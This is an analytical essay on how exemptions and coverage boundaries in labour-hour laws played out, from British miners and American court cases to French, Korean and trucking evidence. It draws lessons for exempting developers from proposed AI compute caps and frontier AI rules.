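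The outcome would depend heavily on whether the law covered a trade by default. Suppose that 40% of a trade's workers support an eight-hour law, 30% oppose it and the rest do not vote. They would keep their long hours if the law applied only where a majority of all workers asked for it, but would get the eight-hour day if it applied unless a majority refused it.

The coal miners of Durham and Northumberland showed how hard it could be to decide whose vote should count. The men who cut the coal there already worked about seven hours a day, usually in two shifts, but the boys who moved it worked longer because one set of boys served both shifts. An eight-hour limit for everyone underground would have upset this arrangement, so the miners' leaders in these counties opposed a law that most other British miners wanted. The other coalfields could have outvoted them in a national vote of miners,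 while a vote by county could have let the men keep their own short day at the boys' expense.

Parliament adopted neither plan. In 1908 it passed an eight-hour law for coal miners, including those of Durham and Northumberland, but most other men still had no legal limit. Britain declined to ratify the international eight-hours convention of 1919, and adults had no general limit on their working week until 1998.

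A trade that chose short hours would still face competition from other trades, as Webb warned in his 1910 preface to Hutchins and Harrison's book. The "sweated" trades, such as cheap clothing and furniture, combined long hours with pay too low to live on. They wore their workers out and left charities and poor relief to support them, which Webb considered a hidden subsidy. Regulated industries could lose customers, investment and able managers to these trades even if they sold different products. For example, a foreign buyer might spend money on cheap British clothes instead of British machinery.

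The argument counts against leaving coverage to each trade. Sweated workers needed the law most but would have found it hardest to organise a vote, because they were often scattered among homes and small workshops. Webb's evidence that the problem was growing is weaker. He claimed that more people worked in sweated conditions in 1910 than ever before, but conceded that their share of the workforce might not have risen.

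### Whom could an American state protect?

In the United States, judges as well as legislators decided whom an hours law could cover. In 1895, New York limited bakery workers to 10 hours a day and 60 a week. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four, ruling that it interfered with the freedom of bakers and their employers to make contracts. The court had already upheld an eight-hour day for miners in Utah because their work was dangerous. The majority in *Lochner* considered baking an ordinary occupation, though Justice John Marshall Harlan cited evidence in his dissent that flour dust and heat damaged bakers' health.

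Three years later, in *Muller v. Oregon*, the court unanimously upheld a ten-hour limit for women in factories and laundries. The justices reasoned that women were physically weaker and at a disadvantage in competing for a living, and that long hours could harm future mothers. A state could now limit women's hours in jobs where it might not be able to limit men's.

The limit could also make a woman less useful to an employer than a man who was free to stay late. *Who Did Protective Legislation Protect?*, a study of American states in 1880, notes that scholars have asked whether men supported such laws for that reason. The laws did keep some women out of jobs. Leah Rosenfeld, an employee of the Southern Pacific railway, applied to run its station at Thermal, California, where the working day could exceed ten hours in the harvest season. The company gave the job to a man with less seniority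 and defended its decision by citing California's limits on women's hours and on the weights they could lift. A federal appeals court ruled in her favour in 1971, holding that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 overrode the state's limits.

The court accepted a limit for men much sooner. In *Bunting v. Oregon* (1917), it upheld a ten-hour day for nearly everyone in mills and factories. Employees could work up to three more hours if the employer paid them time and a half. The law ended the difference between men and women in Oregon's factories, but it did not cover other workplaces. It also exempted watchmen and emergency repairs.

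### The Fair Labor Standards Act

Employers in a state that limited hours still had to compete with employers in states that did not. In 1916, Congress tried to address the same problem in child labour by banning interstate trade in goods from factories that employed young children. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), holding that Congress had no power to protect one state's manufacturers from competitors in another state with lower standards.

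Congress tried again with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a national minimum wage and required employers to pay covered employees time and a half for hours above a weekly threshold. The threshold began at 44 hours and fell to 40 by late 1940. Employers may exceed it if they pay the overtime rate, so the Act does not cap hours. With a 40-hour threshold, a covered employee earning 40 cents an hour would cost $22 for a 50-hour week, compared with $20 for an exempt employee at the same hourly rate.

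The Act at first covered only about a fifth of the labour force. It applied to people who worked in interstate commerce or made goods for it, and exempted farm workers, many employees of local shops, and managers and professionals. Domestic servants also fell outside it. Leaving out local barbers made some economic sense, because they do not compete with barbers in other states. But farmers sold cotton and grain all over the country, so the same reasoning cannot explain the farming exemption. Politics is a better explanation, since farm interests were powerful in Congress and southern members opposed federal control over the pay of Black workers, many of whom worked in farming or domestic service.

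Fred Darby, who ran a lumber business in Georgia, challenged the Act after prosecutors charged him with breaking its rules on pay and hours. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer*. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that Congress could stop employers from using interstate trade to spread poor working conditions. A Georgia mill that sold lumber more cheaply by underpaying its workers put pressure on mills in states with better standards.

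Stone applied this reasoning to small producers as well. One small mill might have little effect on the market, but many together could have a large one, so Congress could regulate them all. This is a strong argument against exempting small firms that sell the same product as larger ones, though it does not apply where small firms serve a separate market.

Employers could also send work to people's homes, where nobody could easily check how long they worked. The same problem had arisen earlier in Britain with fustian cutters. In the United States, federal officials banned most home production in several garment and accessory industries during the Second World War because they could not otherwise enforce the Fair Labor Standards Act. The Supreme Court upheld their power to do so in *Gemsco v. Walling* (1945).

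Congress later narrowed the exemptions. It extended coverage to many employees of large retail businesses in 1961, to hospitals, schools and many other workplaces in 1966, and to domestic workers in 1974. Workers on large farms gained the federal minimum wage in 1966, but not overtime pay. More than 80 years after the first exemption, federal law still does not require overtime pay for most farm workers, although some states do.

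### One day of rest, with or without exceptions

A shop exempt from a Sunday-closing law can sell on Sundays without competition from the shops that must close. In 1959, Pennsylvania banned the Sunday sale of clothing, furniture and many other goods. Abraham Braunfeld and several other Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers in Philadelphia already closed from Friday evening to Saturday evening for religious reasons, and had relied on Sunday trade to make up for it. The new law would leave them only five full trading days a week while most competitors had six, and Braunfeld said he could not stay in business. The shopkeepers argued that the law violated their freedom of religion.

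The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961). Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of the six justices in the majority, accepted that the law made their religion more expensive to practise, but he found that it did not forbid the practice. Some states exempted people who rested on another day, and Warren said this might well be the wiser policy, but he did not think the Constitution required it.

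Warren gave several reasons why a state might refuse an exemption. Shops that opened on Sunday would disturb the common day of rest, and police would have to enforce the law on two days instead of one. An exempt shopkeeper might also gain an advantage over competitors who had to close. Others might then claim a religious duty to rest on whichever day brought them the least business, and officials would have to decide whether such claims were sincere.

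The advantage shrinks as more shops have the exemption. Suppose a town has ten similar shops, and people spend $900 on Saturdays and $500 on Sundays however many are open. If one shop closes on Saturday and opens on Sunday, it loses $90 and earns the full $500. If five shops do this, each earns $100 on Sunday, but any one of them could earn $150 by opening on Saturday instead, alongside the five shops already open then. Nobody would then have a commercial reason to invent a religious belief. Warren's concern is therefore most convincing when few shops qualify and Sunday trade is valuable.

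Justice William Brennan thought the difficulties were mostly imaginary. He noted in his dissent that 21 of the 34 states with general Sunday laws already had such an exemption, and that nobody had shown those states were noisier or their police more overworked. He also rejected the complaint about unfair advantage, comparing it to an objection the court had dismissed when Congress excused religious objectors from military service. Justice Potter Stewart, also dissenting, thought it cruel to make a shopkeeper choose between his faith and his livelihood. Brennan's comparison with other states is the only practical evidence on either side, and it suggests that states could manage the exemption, though it does not show how much money exempt shops made.

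The shopkeepers asked to close on a different day, not to trade for longer than everyone else, so their request is easier to defend than an exemption with no limit. Mill similarly thought that a few people could work on the common day of rest if they had another day off.

Sunday laws had other exceptions that required no such exchange. The court upheld Maryland's law on the same day. That law let shops sell tobacco, milk and petrol on Sundays, but the state prosecuted employees of a discount store for selling items such as floor wax and a toy submarine. Over the next two decades many states repealed or weakened their Sunday laws. Pennsylvania's highest court struck down the state's law in 1978, in *Kroger Co. v. O'Hara Township*, because the law had so many exceptions that it no longer made sense as a way to give people a common day of rest.

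## What do economists find where coverage of a labour law ends?

When a labour law covers only some workers, economists can compare them with similar workers it leaves out. If hours fall among the covered workers but stay the same among the others, the law is probably the cause. Employers can distort this comparison by moving people or work into or out of the law's coverage, but that movement is also worth measuring because it affects how much a partial limit achieves.

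Few of the laws that economists have studied this way are caps. Among those below, only the American limits on women's hours, South Korea's 52-hour week and the limit on truckers' driving time forbid extra hours outright. Overtime laws allow extra hours but require employers to pay more for them. Other labour laws don't concern hours and apply only to firms with at least a certain number of employees. Research on overtime pay and firm size shows how employers behave near a boundary, but it may understate the pressure to get around a ban, because employers can't make banned hours legal by paying more.

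### Managers in name only

The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts managers from overtime pay only if they earn at least a set salary, which for years was $455 a week. They must also do managerial work, such as directing at least two other people. To check this, an inspector has to find out what the employee does all day, whereas an employer can change a job title at no cost.

Suppose a hotel pays a front-desk clerk $455 for a 40-hour week, or about $11.38 an hour. If she works 50 hours, the hotel owes her another $171 for the ten extra hours at time and a half. If it calls her a manager and nobody challenges the title, it pays nothing extra. At a salary of $450, the new title would save nothing, so the hotel has a reason to pay her just enough to reach the salary threshold.

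In *Too Many Managers*, Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023) looked for this behaviour in American job listings. They found that the use of managerial titles for salaried jobs jumped by 485% just above $455 a week. The titles included "carpet shampoo manager", "assistant bingo manager" and, for a front-desk clerk, "director of first impressions".

Better-paid jobs are more likely to be managerial anyway, so the researchers checked whether something other than the overtime law could explain the jump. They found no similar jump at other salary levels, among hourly employees of the same firms (whom a title cannot exempt from overtime), or in five states that set their own salary thresholds. It is hard to think of another cause that would operate only at $455, only for salaried staff and only in states that use the federal figure.

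The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. In a draft from January 2021, Cohen and colleagues put the jump at 89%, so the figure must depend heavily on the data or the method. The 2023 version is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. It estimates that employers save about 13.5% for each such manager, but this is also hard to interpret, because one version of the abstract describes it as a share of overtime expenses and another as a share of compensation costs.

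Job listings also don't show how long anyone worked, but a lawsuit against Family Dollar, a discount chain, gives some idea. Its "store managers" worked 60 to 90 hours a week, mostly stocking shelves, running the cash register and cleaning, and they said they spent only five to ten of those hours managing. They won $35 million in unpaid overtime for 1,424 employees, or about $24,600 each.

Cohen and colleagues found that this use of titles was 53% to 92% higher in states whose laws protected workers less. An exemption based on a description is therefore safest where the people who might object have some power. An AI cap that exempted medical models would have the same weakness if no inspector checked that the models labelled medical really were.

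### French firms with 49 employees

A firm can also stay outside a law by staying small. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, and unusually many firms stop just short of that size. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used this pattern to estimate what the laws cost. They built a model in which more able managers run larger firms, fitted it to data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, and calculated how large the firms would have been without the rules.

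Economists estimate that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Suppose a firm pays this tax on its whole wage bill once it has 50 employees. A firm that grows from 49 employees to 52 then pays 2.3% on all 52, or about 1.2 people's wages. Spread over the three new employees, the tax adds 40% to the cost of each. If the firm grows to 100 instead, it pays 2.3 people's wages in tax, which adds only 4.5% to the cost of each of the 51 new employees. The threshold therefore discourages a firm that would grow slightly past it far more than one that expects to become much larger.

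The estimated cost of the rules to the economy depends on how freely wages adjust. In the published paper, Garicano and colleagues put it at 3.4% of national income, given how slowly French wages adjust, and at 1.3% if wages adjust freely. An earlier version, which used data from 2002 to 2007, gave less than 1% with flexible wages and more than 5% if wages could not fall. These differences make the estimate of total cost much less reliable than the finding that firms avoid the threshold. The calculation also leaves out the value of the rules to the workers they protected.

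In the earlier version, workers lost most from the rules, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained. An exemption for small firms can therefore help their owners without helping workers in general. The French rules are closer to California's revenue threshold for AI developers than to a compute cap. A developer with sales just below such a threshold might limit its sales to stay below it, but one that hoped to lead the industry would have little reason to.

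### Men's hours under laws for women

American states passed laws limiting women's working hours from 1848 to the 1920s. In 1980 the economist Elisabeth Landes argued that these laws had reduced women's employment as well as their hours. Goldin (1988), in *Maximum Hours Legislation and Female Employment*, re-examined the evidence and found much smaller effects. The laws had only slightly reduced the hours that manufacturers scheduled in 1920, and they seemed to have reduced men's hours as much as women's. Goldin also found that stricter laws did not reduce women's share of manufacturing jobs.

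A limit on women's hours could also shorten men's if both worked on the same production line and the men could not run it alone. British mill workers had hoped for this. But Goldin suggests that men's hours may instead have fallen because workers of both sexes wanted a shorter day and won it during the First World War, when employers were short of labour. In that case, the laws for women were a result of this demand, and men might have gained the shorter day without them. This is the main difficulty in comparing states, because a state with strong unions might have passed a strict law and also had short hours for other reasons. Goldin's figures also describe scheduled hours, which may differ from the hours people worked.

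Some women may have lost work because of a limit even if women's share of manufacturing jobs didn't change. Leah Rosenfeld, for instance, was competing with a man for one railway post, and the company could choose him. In a factory where men and women depend on each other's work, the employer has less to gain from replacing the women. Rival AI companies are closer to Rosenfeld's position, because an uncapped competitor can keep training its models when a capped laboratory has to stop.

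### Overtime pay for California's men

California had long required employers to pay most women time and a half for work beyond eight hours in a day, and in 1980 it extended the rule to men. Federal law already required overtime pay, but only beyond 40 hours in a week. A man who worked four ten-hour days in a week was entitled to no overtime pay under federal law but to eight hours of it under the new California rule.

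Hamermesh and Trejo (2000), in *The Demand for Hours of Labor*, used this change to test whether wider coverage reduces overtime. Their data on hours came from a large national household survey for 1973, 1985 and 1991. Because California men's overtime could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the law, they subtracted the change among men in other states. They also compared the men with women in California, who were covered by the rule throughout and would also have been affected by any local downturn.

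Daily overtime among California's men fell substantially compared with men elsewhere, and the comparisons that used women showed a stronger effect. The researchers estimate an elasticity of at least −0.5, so a 1% rise in the price of an overtime hour reduces overtime by at least 0.5%. Time and a half raises that price by 50%, which would reduce overtime by roughly a quarter or more.

An earlier version of the paper, which used data from only 1973 and 1985, gave an elasticity of at least −0.7, which implies a fall of about 35%. With so few years of data, the estimate depends on which years the researchers choose, and something else may have changed for men in California between those years. Another group of economists doubted that the daily rule mattered much. According to Stanford News, they estimated that workers would have earned nearly all their overtime under a 40-hour weekly rule anyway.

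Employers may also respond by cutting basic pay. Cohen and colleagues cite 1991 research by Trejo that found firms adjust pay to offset the cost of overtime. Suppose a worker earns $10 an hour for 50 hours a week, or $500, and a new law requires time and a half after 40 hours. The employer must now pay for the equivalent of 55 hours. If it can cut the basic rate to $9.09, the worker still does 50 hours for $500. A true cap on hours doesn't allow this, because the last ten hours are illegal at any wage.

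California's experience suggests that extending a rule to more people can change what their employers do, even when an older rule partly overlaps with it. It is weaker evidence about people who can refuse a rule or move elsewhere, since few men would have left California because of a rule that raised their overtime pay.

### France's 35-hour week

Governments sometimes apply a limit to large firms first to give small ones time to adjust. France did this when it reduced the standard working week from 39 hours to 35. The change applied to firms with more than 20 employees in 2000 and to smaller firms two years later. Employers could still exceed 35 hours by paying for overtime, within other legal limits, so it was not a strict cap.

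In *The 35-Hour Workweek in France*, Estevão and Sá (2008) used the French labour force survey to compare workers in large and small firms while the 35-hour limit applied only to large ones. More people in large firms took second jobs, and some moved to small firms where they could still work longer hours. Hourly wages rose in large firms relative to small ones. An employee who kept the same monthly pay for 35 hours instead of 39 cost 11% more an hour, and large firms replaced some of their workers with unemployed people they could pay less. The net effect on total employment was not statistically significant.

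These movements bear on the idea that a common limit frees people from a rat race. The people who took second jobs or changed employers evidently wanted more hours or more money than the shorter week gave them. But people who were happy with the shorter week had no reason to do either, so we cannot tell from these movements which group was larger.

Movement between firms also complicates the comparison. If 100 people leave large firms for small ones, employment falls by 100 in one group and rises by 100 in the other, a difference of 200 although no job has disappeared. Similarly, a partial AI cap could look more effective than it was if researchers left capped laboratories for exempt ones. Progress would slow at the first and speed up at the second, and much of the difference between them would come from the move. The French government also reduced payroll charges for firms that negotiated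 shorter hours, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the limit.

### South Korea's 52-hour week

South Korea has a stricter limit. Its standard week is 40 hours, and employers may normally add at most 12 hours of overtime. The government applied the 52-hour limit to organisations with at least 300 employees in July 2018, those with 50 to 299 in January 2020 and those with five to 49 in July 2021. Workplaces with fewer than five employees are still exempt.

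An earlier Korean reform, which lowered the standard week from 44 hours to 40, also applied to large employers first. In 2017 Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee studied it together with a similar change in Japan. Cohen and colleagues summarise the study's result as a positive association between mandatory cuts in overtime and workers' satisfaction with life. The rat-race theory predicts this when a law shortens everyone's hours at once. But the association is only modest support for the theory, because people may also enjoy free time for reasons unrelated to escaping a contest.

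South Korea's chip industry has tried for years to have its researchers exempted from the 52-hour workweek limit. In January 2026, parliament passed a law to support the industry but left out the exemption after unions objected, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Mega-special zone law needs a 52-hour workweek exemption*. The ruling Democratic Party then revived the exemption as part of a plan for special economic zones, including a vast chip complex in the south-west.

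The Korea Times' *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* (2026) describes the proposal, which the party introduced on 20 October. It would cover people in the zones who develop new products or technologies and whose employment income is in the top 3%. They could agree in writing with their employers on hours, breaks, days off and overtime outside the usual legal limits. The party also promised a second version without the labour exemptions, and parliament is to work out a final text from both.

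A high salary may give researchers enough bargaining power to refuse unreasonable demands, which is one reason to exempt only the best paid. But these researchers probably also compete for promotion, so we can't tell from a signed agreement whether they would rather everyone stopped at 52 hours. The same problem arises with Britain's opt-out.

Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan defended the exemption on 25 November by citing foreign competition. According to CNA's *South Korea minister pushes longer R&D hours to keep pace with China*, he had heard in Shenzhen that a research project that takes a year in South Korea can be finished in three months in China. Longer hours cannot explain most of that gap. A Korean team working 52 hours a week would have to work 208 to go four times as fast, and a week has only 168. Kim also credited China's more efficient organisations, which an exemption from the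 hours limit would not give South Korea.

President Lee Jae Myung sees little practical value in the exemption because employers can already use four flexible schemes, he said on 29 November, according to OhmyNews' *'초광역특구 주52시간 예외'에 이 대통령 "실익 없는데 굳이?"*. He recalled insisting on time and a half for any extra hours during parliament's debate on the chip law, after which businesses gave up the exemption without much resistance. He took this to mean that part of its appeal had been cheaper overtime. Kim denies that the new exemption would cut anyone's pay. He also objects to one of the existing schemes because companies must reveal details of sensitive projects to get permission for extra hours. This practical difference is missing from the president's argument.

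Each proposed boundary has brought demands for a wider one. Ko Dong-jin, an opposition lawmaker, introduced a bill to exempt qualifying chip researchers throughout the country from working-hour limits. Herald Business' *PPP lawmaker introduces nationwide semiconductor R&D working-hours exemption bill, rejecting Honam-only approach* reports his argument that different rules for the same work would distort competition between companies. The Dong-Ilbo's editorial *Flexible labor rules boost technology competitiveness* (2026) suggested extending flexible hours to other advanced industries, including AI. Korea JoongAng Daily argued for including the people who build chip factories too.

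Unions expect the same spread, which is partly why they oppose the exemption. One union leader also warned that the bill would no longer require employers to record exempt workers' hours, according to OhmyNews' *"초광역특구법 저지" 국회 앞 농성 들어간 124명의 노동자들*. Without those records, it would be hard to tell later whether the exemption had lengthened the working week or sped up research.

The government, employers and unions have been negotiating since 22 September. On 1 December they reached their first agreement, on labour relations and narrowing the gaps between companies, according to Segye Ilbo's *'초광역특구' 노사정 첫 합의…격차 완화 협력키로*. They had not agreed on the exemption from the 52-hour limit and planned to meet again on 4 December.

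### How much output do long hours add?

Both sides of the Korean dispute tend to assume that more hours produce more research. Some of the best evidence on long hours comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where investigators recorded the hours and output of workers, most of them women. Pencavel (2015) analysed those records with modern statistical methods in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

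Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56. If output was the same, the 56-hour workers produced 25% more per hour. A cap that cut a 70-hour week to 56 would therefore have reduced the factory's output very little, while a cut from 48 hours to 40 would have reduced it by about a sixth.

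The munitions workers did repetitive physical tasks under wartime pressure, and Pencavel's data cover only a few kinds of work. Fatigue may reduce a researcher's output more than a machinist's, because one bad decision can waste weeks. But she may also do her best thinking late at night on a problem she doesn't want to leave. The 49-hour threshold therefore does not establish the right limit for chip research.

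This relief would not extend to a limit on training time, because a computing cluster performs as many operations in its thousandth hour as in its first.

### Truck drivers and electronic logs

American truckers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day. Many used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, federal law required most of them to use an electronic device that logs driving time automatically. The limit stayed the same, but it became much harder to exceed without getting caught. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

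The economists Scott, Balthrop and Miller tested that prediction with data on millions of roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Most large haulage companies already used electronic logs, so the rule changed little for them. The researchers compared these companies with small ones and self-employed drivers, many of whom had to install the devices for the first time (FreightWaves, *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*).

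Drivers obeyed the limit more often. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the worst violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule began and by more than 50% once officials enforced it strictly. But crashes did not fall, and they rose by 11.6% among self-employed drivers and by 9% among companies with two to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Citations for speeding and other unsafe driving also increased, especially among small and medium-sized companies that were new to the devices.

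The researchers' explanation is that drivers tried to fit the same work into less time. Truckers are usually paid by the mile, and the rule limited their hours without changing that. A driver who used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours averaged 50 miles an hour. To cover the same distance within the 11-hour limit, she must average nearly 55, and she may skip breaks or take more risks in traffic.

An industry analyst quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes part of this account. He found that speeding violations had fallen since the rule took effect, and he credits systems that show managers how fast their drivers are going. He does not dispute the finding on crashes. His figures and the study's can both be right if speeding fell across the industry but fell less, or rose, among small companies.

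The study covers only about nine months after the rule began, so it cannot show whether drivers adapted later. Crashes also depend on traffic, weather and the amount of freight on the road. Comparing small companies with large ones removes many of these influences, but not those that affect small companies more than large ones. The evidence that drivers obeyed the limit is therefore stronger than the evidence that obeying it caused crashes.

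Counting only violations would have made the rule look like a clear success. An AI regulator that measured only training hours or pre-training compute could likewise mistake compliance for success if developers kept to the limit but rushed their safety tests to stay on schedule.

### Effects, sizes and conditions

| Effect | Kind of rule | Estimated size | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
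| Relabelling workers as exempt (Cohen and colleagues) | Overtime pay | 485% more managerial titles just above the salary threshold; 89% in an earlier draft | Duties are hard to check and workers have little power |
| Staying below a threshold (Garicano and colleagues) | General size threshold | Rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour | The firm would grow only slightly past the threshold |
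| Shorter hours for uncovered colleagues (Goldin) | Cap on women's hours | Small, and about equal for men and women | People work together, or all workers are already winning shorter hours |
| Less overtime after coverage widens (Hamermesh and Trejo) | Overtime pay | Elasticity of at least −0.5 | Employers cannot offset the cost by lowering basic pay |
| Moving to uncovered firms (Estevão and Sá) | Shorter standard week, large firms first | Some workers moved; no significant net change in employment | Uncovered firms offer similar jobs with longer hours |
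| More output per hour (Pencavel) | None; hours varied in wartime | Output at 70 hours little higher than at 56 | Hours are long enough to exhaust people |
| Obeying the limit but working faster (Scott, Balthrop and Miller) | Cap on driving hours, with new monitoring | Worst violations down 36% to more than 50%; crashes up 9% to 11.6% among small operators | Pay depends on distance |

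## What is the case for exempting some AI developers?

Lawmakers have often exempted small employers from labour laws because complying would cost the employers too much or because inspectors could not visit them all. People who write AI rules give similar reasons for exempting small developers. Some would also exempt developers of any size whose models serve a valuable purpose, such as national defence or medicine.

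### Lines in existing laws and bills

The rules in this table impose duties and set no cap, so an exemption from them saves a developer only paperwork, tests or audits.

| Law or proposal | Developers with duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate models, reduce risks, track incidents, keep models secure |
| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above 10^26 FLOP; strictest rules only for those with at least $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks, incident reports |
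| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Those with the most powerful models | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act bill, all frontier developers | Those with a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
| FRONTIER Act bill, "large" tier | As above, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
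| FRONTIER Act bill, "very large" tier | As above, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether safeguards are adequate |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Those with very large models and either over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research | Test models, publish safety plans, accept outside reviews, report incidents |

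The figures for the federal bill come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Those for Anthropic's framework come from *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts. The duties in Anthropic's row come from the draft bill it later sent to Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override much of those laws, but the House had only referred it to two committees in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

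Whether these definitions cover a developer can depend on whether they require both high revenue and high spending or only one of them. Suppose a start-up has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has spent $2 billion a year of investors' money on AI research for three years and earned only $40 million in total. Anthropic's framework covers it because either high revenue or high spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act leaves it in the lowest tier because the "large" tier requires both. California would not count it as a large developer either.

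In a provision closer to a cap, the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The power would cover every developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP, including smaller ones that the Act exempts from audits.

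The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, only Congress could bring that developer under the rules.

### Why spare small developers?

The usual argument for exemptions is that compliance has a fixed cost. If audits and lawyers cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue spends a tenth of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $5 billion spends a thousandth. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that such costs would leave the market to a few large companies. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and would profit from the exemption.

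Some supporters of an exemption want it to depend on revenue because several developers often contribute to one model, which makes the model's cost harder to establish than a company's revenue. If one company pre-trains a model for $40 million and another fine-tunes it for $10 million, a regulator has to decide whether the second company's model cost $10 million or $50 million. For one small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, these supporters estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that all the research behind it, including Meta's work on the original model, cost nearly $1 billion.

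It is harder to say how much revenue makes a developer large. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Colorado proposal with a threshold of $5 million and a Texas one with a threshold of $100 billion. The Colorado threshold would count many start-ups as large, while the Texas one would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

Another reason is that few companies can build the most dangerous models. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on "the handful of companies" at the frontier and leaves start-ups alone. Governments also employ few people who understand frontier AI, and those people can watch ten companies more closely than a thousand. But the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that risky models may escape the rules if lawmakers set the threshold too high.

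In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models before release. According to TechCentral, it would test every frontier-class model, whatever its country of origin, but exempt start-ups and academic systems. These two rules conflict for a well-funded start-up, which can build a frontier-class model.

### Regulating companies instead of models

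Ball and Ramakrishnan make the most developed case for a size threshold in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply the rules to companies that spend large sums on AI, whatever models those companies build. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into general AI models last year, or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

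Some argue that a model's training compute has become a poor guide to its abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A developer might also run dozens of small models together, and the group would not necessarily be safer than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

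Some dangers come from how a company is run rather than from the properties of its models. A company might let a spy steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. A rule that applies only to models above a certain size does not address these failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each one separately.

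Supervising the company also avoids disputes over when a modified model counts as a new one, because the regulator can ask for regular reports on everything the company is training or using. A rule that applied only once a developer discovered a dangerous ability would be even worse than one based on individual models, since it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to see through this, as they already do in banking and labour law, and think it would be obvious in such a small industry. They say that if many small developers could someday build models that help people make biological weapons, rules for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit that they have no very good solution for everyone else.

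### Do these reasons apply to a cap?

Compliance costs are a much weaker reason for an exemption from a cap. A laboratory with 1,000 H100 chips would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so it could prove that it had obeyed a cap at that level by showing how many chips it owned or rented. If even that is too burdensome, the law can excuse the laboratory from reporting while still requiring it to obey the cap.

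An exemption from the cap itself does not help this laboratory until it grows large enough to reach the cap. By then it can build the kind of model the cap is meant to prevent, so the argument that small developers are harmless no longer applies to it. How long an exempt developer would take to overtake the capped ones depends on how fast chip prices fall and algorithms improve.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold, an exempt company could still be large. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million. Appenzeller and Perault think that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run. If a company spending just under $1 billion a year used 90% of it before the final run, it would have about $100 million left, enough for 10^26 FLOP. But a company that copied published methods and skipped most of the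 research could spend nearly the whole sum on one run and reach almost 10^27 FLOP, nearly ten times the cap.

The argument for supervising companies supports capping each company's total annual compute instead of the compute used for each model. But it gives no reason to let small companies exceed that cap.

Small developers have a better claim to special treatment under a rule that makes them wait. In a partisan commentary on the FRONTIER Act, the newsletter Amuse on X warns that if the government orders a small developer to stop, its investors and engineers may leave before the order ends. A start-up with nine months of cash would use a third of it during a 90-day wait, while an established company would keep selling its older models. But the government could lend the start-up money to survive the wait, rather than let it do work that everyone else has to postpone.

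### Would a limit protect the leading companies?

Many critics think the leading AI companies want a common limit to keep challengers out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing AI development would let established companies cut their heavy spending without fear of being overtaken by a more ambitious rival. New companies would struggle to pay for compliance, and an agreement with China would remove competition from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download.

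The case for an exemption depends heavily on how high the cap is. Suppose the leading developer's best model used 8 × 10^26 FLOP and two challengers have each reached 2 × 10^26. A cap of 10^27 would let the challengers catch up while keeping the leader from moving far ahead. If the cap were 3 × 10^26, neither challenger could train a model as large as the one the leader already sells. The lower cap may be safer, but it protects the leader's advantage unless the leader has to withdraw its existing model. Exempting the challengers would remove that protection, but only by letting them train models as large as the leader's.

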